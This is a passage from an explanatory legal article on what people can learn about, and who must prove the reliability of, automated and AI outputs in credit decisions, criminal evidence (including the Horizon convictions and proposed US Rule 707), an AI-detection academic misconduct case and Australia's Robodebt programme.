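Once it clearly applies, the right to an explanation in Article 86 will matter most when a person makes the final decision. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output", which can include a loan officer's decision to refuse a loan after reading a risk score. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which leaves most fully automated decisions to the GDPR. It also doesn't cover medical devices that are high-risk only under Annex I, so many patients will have no right to an explanation under it.

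The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't mention scores, confidence or error rates, so a bank may try to comply with a general description.

### Credit decisions in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them that they can request those reasons. The lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that it was automated.

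The reasons can still be brief. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining how or why this counted against the applicant. If he has lived at the same address for ten years and the lender's records show one month, he may guess that something is wrong, but the notice doesn't have to include the recorded figure.

If the lender relied on a credit score from a consumer report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles him to that score, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered it. He can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. A score of 640 on a scale from 300 to 850 isn't a probability of repaying, and neither law requires the lender to say how many people with that score default or how often its model is wrong about them.

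### Error rates in American criminal cases

Criminal defendants can sometimes get more, because prosecutors have to share evidence with the defence. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey police sent an image of a robbery suspect to the New York police, whose facial recognition search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Eyewitnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs. His lawyers asked for information about the search, including the software's error rates, the original and edited versions of the image, and the other candidates the software had returned. A trial judge refused the request, but a state appeals court reversed that decision.

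The other candidates can show how uncertain a match was. If the software rated five people almost equally, the person police arrested was a much weaker lead than the word "match" suggests. An edited input image is also a possible source of error, since the software may have responded to a feature that police added or sharpened.

Courts elsewhere have been less willing to order disclosure. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court upheld a conviction although the defendant had not received the other photographs that a facial recognition search returned. The software had marked his photograph with one star to indicate how likely a match was, but the rating was of little use because the analyst who ran the search didn't know how many stars were possible.

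In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing even though the tool's developer kept secret how the factors were weighted. The court noted that the defendant could check the answers and public records used to produce the score. It also required written warnings about the tool's limitations.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave the defence access to the trade-secret source code of a DNA analysis program, under an order to keep it confidential. The defendant's own expert could then test the software. Under the CJEU's ruling, by contrast, an authority or court may examine the secret material without showing it to the person affected.

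### Which facts a person can obtain today

The table covers credit decisions. The EU column covers only those where Article 22 applies, because the bank either decided automatically or drew strongly on an agency's score.

| Fact about the output | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Yes, including the credit profile actually used | Yes, if the lender used a credit score from a consumer report |
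| Input data | Yes, the applicant's own personal data | The consumer report, but not necessarily the lender's other data |
| Reasons | An explanation of how the company used the data | The specific main reasons, often as short labels |
| Confidence or uncertainty | No explicit right | No explicit right |
| Disagreement among comparable models | Arguable, but no court ruling establishes it | No explicit right |
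| Error rate for similar people | No explicit right | No explicit right |

In the EU, the applicant sends his request to the bank and, if an agency produced the score, to the agency as well. They normally have one month to reply. He should ask for the data and the profile actually used in the decision, because the first answer CK received contained a score that didn't match her refusal. In the United States, the lender's notice names the agency that supplied the report, and he can request his copy from that agency.

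He can also ask for the error rate among people like him, but a company may refuse or may never have measured it. In the EU, his most promising option is then to complain to the data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs for its work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes test results for many facial recognition algorithms, some of them broken down by sex, age and region of birth. A defendant who knows which algorithm the police used can look up its results, though a blurred image from a shop camera may produce far more errors than the photographs in the test.

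## Who has to prove in a dispute that an output was reliable or unreliable?

People often can't get the error rate for cases like theirs, so it matters who has the burden of proof. Missing evidence helps the defendant if the prosecutor must prove that an output was right, but it helps the prosecutor if the defendant must prove that the output was wrong.

English criminal courts assume that a computer worked properly until someone raises a real doubt. American federal courts require a party offering expert evidence to show that the evidence is reliable, but a party may be able to avoid this test by offering an AI output without an expert. When a student in New York challenged his university's finding that AI had written his essay, the court asked only whether the university had a rational basis for the finding and had followed its own rules.

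### The presumption that a computer was working

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the rule in England and Wales as a rebuttable presumption that the computer was operating correctly at the time in question. "Rebuttable" means that evidence can overturn it. In a criminal trial it works like this:

1. The prosecution produces a computer record, such as a shop's accounts.
2. The court assumes that the computer was working unless the defendant raises a real issue about it.
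3. If he does, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was working accurately.

Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, explained the last step to the House of Lords on 10 March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026). The defendant only has to raise a doubt, but to do so he needs some sign of a fault, and the records that could reveal one usually belong to the prosecution or its supplier.

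Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had not been used improperly, that it had been operating properly at all material times, and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer who wants the protection back, recounted this history in February 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She argued that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases.

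Section 69 was easier to satisfy than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills at Marks & Spencer had been working. But the prosecution still had to show that no fault had affected the disputed record itself.

An AI system can also be wrong when it is working properly. A working till gives the right total, but facial recognition software that works exactly as its developers intended will sometimes match an innocent person, so presuming that the software worked does little to show that a particular match is correct. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, proposes three levels of scrutiny, for complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies and regulated rule-based devices. It also proposes shifting the burden of proof to the prosecution and its expert witnesses.

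### What happened in the Horizon cases

The worst failures involved Horizon, ordinary accounting software that Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office used in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon.

One was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon before a court jailed her in 2010 for stealing about £74,000 that the system showed as missing. Lee Castleton fought a civil claim over about £25,000 and lost in 2007. The judge held that he had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong, and legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

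It is uncertain how much the presumption contributed to these injustices. The journalist Nick Wallis writes in *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* (Post Office Scandal) that, as far as he knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. Castleton had the burden of proof because he had a duty to account for the Post Office's money. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), it mainly blamed the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. It also found that the Post Office had acted as if the accused had to prove that no money was missing.

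A presumption can encourage that attitude even if no one mentions it in court. But section 69 alone might not have protected the subpostmasters. Years after its repeal, some Fujitsu witness statements still used nearly the same wording to assert that the system had been operating properly. The defendants needed the record of Horizon's known errors.

The Court of Appeal asked whether Horizon data had been essential to the prosecution and whether there was independent evidence of a loss. Three of the 42 appeals failed because the data had not been essential. The court didn't require each subpostmaster to identify the software bug behind their shortfall. General evidence that Horizon was unreliable was therefore enough to overturn a conviction if no independent evidence supported the output in that case.

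Overall accuracy is a poor defence of such a system, because prosecutors see only the branches where it shows money missing. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year and the software wrongly shows a shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99% of the time, but it still produces 12 false shortfalls a year, or 180 over 15 years.

Parliament quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions by statute in 2024, but disputes continue over Capture, an earlier Post Office program that branches installed from floppy disks. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

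### The case for keeping the presumption

The government estimates that the prosecution relies on some kind of computer evidence in 90% of criminal cases. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as CCTV footage or notes from an emergency department. Levitt, who said she had been a defence lawyer, argued that removing the presumption would not be neutral. She said that because whoever asserts something must prove it, the prosecution would have to prove in every case that each device had worked, and defence lawyers would insist on that proof.

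Her best example was messages between a defendant and a complainant in a rape or domestic abuse case. The prosecution might have to prove that both the phone and the social media platform were working. Most platforms are based abroad, and British police can't compel them to state that their computers were working. Some prosecutions might be delayed, and others might become impossible.

This is a good argument against requiring proof in every case, but reformers had already moved away from that. In February Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, but by March she had a narrower proposal, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's March *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. A judge could have rejected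 a pointless challenge to CCTV footage. Levitt objected that the clause would still cover routine material such as a single downloaded phone message. Arguments about which challenges are reasonable would certainly take time.

Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, replied that other countries are stricter and their courts still function. He said, citing a letter from Levitt, that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. Levitt said the comparisons needed more work. Authentication also doesn't establish that an output is correct, since an authentic, unaltered printout from Horizon could still show a shortfall that never existed.

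Courts could also reduce their burden by judging systems instead of individual records. An earlier reform proposal, whose text Wallis reproduces, listed what a court could consider, including security measures, error correction, independent audits and industry standards. Many trials could then rely on the same audit. But nearly everything on the list concerns the system in general, so a court could accept that a system was reliable without learning that it had failed at one branch on one day. The old section 69 at least addressed such failures.

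### What the government has done since 2025

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from 21 January to April 2025. Levitt reported that respondents disagreed about whether there was a problem. Some thought the Horizon convictions were due more to prosecutors withholding information than to faulty computers. Experts who wanted reform disagreed about how to define computer evidence.

The government decided to change court procedure instead of the law of evidence. It promised to invite the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, an independent body that writes binding rules for criminal courts, to require safeguards and fuller disclosure when computer evidence could be "determinative of an issue in the case". Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment in response.

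The Horizon defendants lacked fuller disclosure, and Horizon data was often the main evidence against them, so it would clearly have counted as determinative. Facial recognition is harder to classify. If eyewitnesses pick out a suspect whom the software suggested, as in *State v. Arteaga*, a prosecutor could argue that their identification is the determinative evidence, even though they saw his photograph only because of the software.

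On 1 May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. According to the committee's *Minutes* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly.

The agenda describes the draft as rules to promote compliance with sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers business records. Section 129 applies when a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, and it requires proof that the information was accurate. It expressly leaves in place the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Such rules would help a defendant whose details a clerk had typed incorrectly, but it is less clear that they would help a defendant if a software bug caused the error.

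The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's June *Minutes* (2026) record its agreement that its rules can't determine whether expert evidence is admissible, which judges decide under the common law. If the same is true of computer evidence, the committee can require notice and disclosure but can't abolish the presumption. Its next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October 2026 and didn't change the rules on hearsay evidence. None of these steps removed the presumption.

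### How American courts test expert evidence

In American federal courts, the party that offers expert evidence has to justify it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, it must convince the judge that each of the following is more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge decide the facts.
- The testimony has a basis in sufficient facts or data.
- The expert's principles and methods are reliable.
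- The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The Supreme Court told judges in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) to consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested a method and how often it errs. A low error rate is evidence that the method is generally reliable. The party offering the expert's testimony must also show that the expert applied the method reliably in that case, where a blurred photograph or a wrong entry may matter more than the average error rate.

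"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the evidence meets these conditions. It doesn't mean an output with a 51% chance of being right is good enough. If the judge admits the evidence, the other side can still challenge it, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the output by itself. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on facial recognition software and has no idea how it works. Jesse Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee, which proposes changes to the evidence rules.

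Other rules don't fill the gap. The hearsay rule is unlikely to apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software. A certificate under Rule 902(13) can establish that a printout came from a particular system, but not that the result is right. Rule 901(b)(9) addresses whether a process "produces an accurate result", but sets a much lower standard of proof than Rule 702.

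### Proposed Rule 707 and the objections to it

To close the gap, the committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. If the same conclusion from a human witness would fall under Rule 702, the machine's output would have to pass Rule 702's four tests. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments.

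Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice (2026), an organisation of trial lawyers, pointed out that the committee had originally been concerned with machine learning. It doubted that exempting simple instruments would narrow the rule enough. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's goal but argued that its text would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence.

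A few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert or whether unbiased tests of the software could be enough.

In May 2026, the committee redrafted the rule to cover artificial intelligence instead of everything machine-generated, but kept the four tests. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give reasonable notice so the other side has a fair opportunity to respond.

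The expert's explanation is for the judge, who decides whether to admit the output. The jury might then see the output without hearing from the expert. In its note, the committee acknowledges that the lack of cross-examination is a concern and suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume an output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

Under the note, judges should also look beyond a system's average accuracy. They would usually consider whether the training data represents the population in the case and whether anyone has tested the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. They would also ask whether independent evaluators had assessed the system and whether someone could reproduce or audit the output. The party relying on the output would have to answer these questions.

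Even when an error rate is low, a judge has to work out what it means for the case. Suppose tests show that facial recognition software wrongly matches only one in 100,000 innocent people to a photograph. A search of a database of 2 million would still return about 20 innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in it. A judge who heard only the one-in-100,000 figure would badly underestimate the chance that a match was wrong.

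The note is less strict about explanations. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. That seems sensible, given how little explanations prove about whether an output is right. But the choice of test cases then becomes decisive, because the finding of reliability depends on those studies.

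Limiting the rule to AI also has a drawback, because it might not have helped the defendants in the Horizon cases. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define. A risk-scoring system fits that definition, but accounting software that adds up a branch's transactions probably doesn't.

### Why Rule 707 is not in force

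The committee decided not to publish the redraft for public comment yet. It wanted technology experts and others to examine it at the autumn 2026 meeting and help decide whether a new rule was necessary at all. The *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments* (Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, 2026), the package of proposals published in August 2026, includes changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not Rule 707. These packages normally appear each August, and a rule takes effect more than two years after publication. If the committee published Rule 707 in August 2027, it would probably not apply before December 2029.

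The proposed change to Rule 104 would state that, unless another rule provides otherwise, the party offering evidence must show that the facts making it admissible are more likely than not true. The Supreme Court already requires this, but the rule's current text doesn't include it. The change would not by itself bring an AI output under Rule 702.

The committee has drafted a different order of proof for suspected deepfakes but is holding it in reserve. The party objecting to a video would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. Only then would the other side have to show that the video was more likely than not authentic. This resembles the English approach to computers and has a similar purpose. Without the first requirement, anyone could force the other side to prove that every recording is real. In a survey of federal judges, only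 15 of the 931 who responded had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

Requiring people who dispute an output to first produce some evidence against it is fairer when the output is a video than when it is a risk score. A person shown in a fake video knows that he was somewhere else and may be able to show it. Someone disputing a risk score generally can't tell from the score what went wrong, or even whether anything did.

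### Newby v. Adelphi University

Many disputes about AI outputs start outside court. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted an essay for a world civilisation course in November 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with it. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, because the detection service Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%.

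Newby denied that AI had written the essay. His parents ran it through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and he submitted the results, which he said gave a 0% chance of AI authorship. The university's academic integrity officer found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The same officer rejected his appeal, writing that the faculty members who had reviewed the report found the professor's evidence sufficient.

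When Newby went to court in July 2025, he didn't have to prove that he had written the essay himself. As Marber (2026) explains in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, New York judges give private universities broad discretion over discipline, but they can annul a finding if it has no rational basis in the evidence or if the university has not substantially followed its own rules. Adelphi had its own burden of proof to meet before the case reached court, because its code of conduct required a finding to be more likely than not to be true, based on the relevant information.

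Randy Sue Marber, the judge, annulled the finding on 28 January 2026 and ordered the university to remove it from his record. She gave several reasons:

- An email that the professor sent Newby after the finding undermined the accusation.
- The integrity officer had not considered the two contrary detector results.
- The university had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, as its code promised.
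- The officer who made the finding also decided the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

The email is weaker evidence than Marber's ruling suggests. The professor wrote that he had expected the integrity office to decide for itself whether Newby was responsible. He advised Newby to reply that he disagreed and that AI had not written the essay, but the professor did not say he had changed his own mind. The failure to consider Newby's evidence and the lack of a real appeal are stronger grounds for the ruling.

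Marber did not decide whether Turnitin's result was accurate or discuss the detector's error rate in her judgment. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text that its software classifies as AI-written, not the probability that the classification is correct, so the 100% score does not mean that the text was certainly AI-written.

The other two results don't prove that Newby wrote the essay either. A two-to-one majority among detectors means little if nobody knows how accurate each one is on essays like his. A student could also try ten detectors and submit the two most favourable results. But the disagreement was a good reason to look for better evidence, such as drafts or the tutor's account, before punishing him.

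Despite its name, the Supreme Court of Nassau County is a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow its ruling. A university that gave a student an adviser, considered his evidence and sent his appeal to someone new might be able to defend a finding that rested on the same 100% score.

### A debt that people had to disprove

A court can reject an output without measuring an error rate or finding a mistake in the person's file, as an Australian benefits case shows. Under the Robodebt programme, the government compared people's benefit payments with their annual income from tax records. If someone didn't supply payslips, it spread that income evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded back any benefits that looked too high as a result. In practice, people had to prove they didn't owe the money.

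Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits in the second half. The formula assigns her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The arithmetic and the annual figure are correct, but the result is not reliable evidence of her income while she was on benefits.

Deanna Amato challenged a debt that the government had calculated in this way. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government gave in, and the Federal Court declared that the information used could not show that she owed the debt. She didn't need to know how many of the programme's other debts were wrong, because the court could see that annual income alone doesn't show what a person earned in a particular fortnight.

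Few AI outputs can be challenged so simply. A face match or a risk score usually carries some information about the person, so the dispute is about how much. But it is still worth asking first whether the output carries any, because answering that requires neither the model nor its test results.

### How the burdens compare

| Dispute | Who has to show what | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer evidence in an English criminal trial | The defendant must raise a real doubt; the prosecution must then prove that the computer was accurate | Evidence of faults; in *Hamilton*, general unreliability and no independent evidence of a loss |
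| Expert evidence in a US federal court | The party offering it must show that it is reliable | How reliable the method is in general and how well the expert applied it in this case |
| AI output without an expert, under draft Rule 707 | The same, ordinarily through an expert and with notice | Tests in similar circumstances and the inputs in this case |
| *Newby v. Adelphi* | The student had to show that the finding was irrational or broke the university's rules | The professor's email, evidence the university ignored and an unfair procedure |
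| *Amato v Commonwealth* | The government needed information capable of showing a debt | A method that could not show income in a given fortnight |

An affected person therefore needs different evidence in each setting. In England, a defendant should ask for the system's error logs and reports of similar faults, because he has to raise a doubt before the prosecution has to prove that the system was reliable. In an American federal court, he can ask how the software performed on photographs or people like those in his case, and argue that Rule 702 should apply even without an expert. A student should submit contrary evidence early and in writing, since a court may later ask whether the university considered it.

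All of these rules take effect only after someone has acted on the output. Police can arrest someone based on a match that a judge would not let a jury see, as Alain Vizcay Osorio says happened to him. A bank can refuse a loan without proving anything to a court. Most people therefore depend first on whether the person reading the output checks it.
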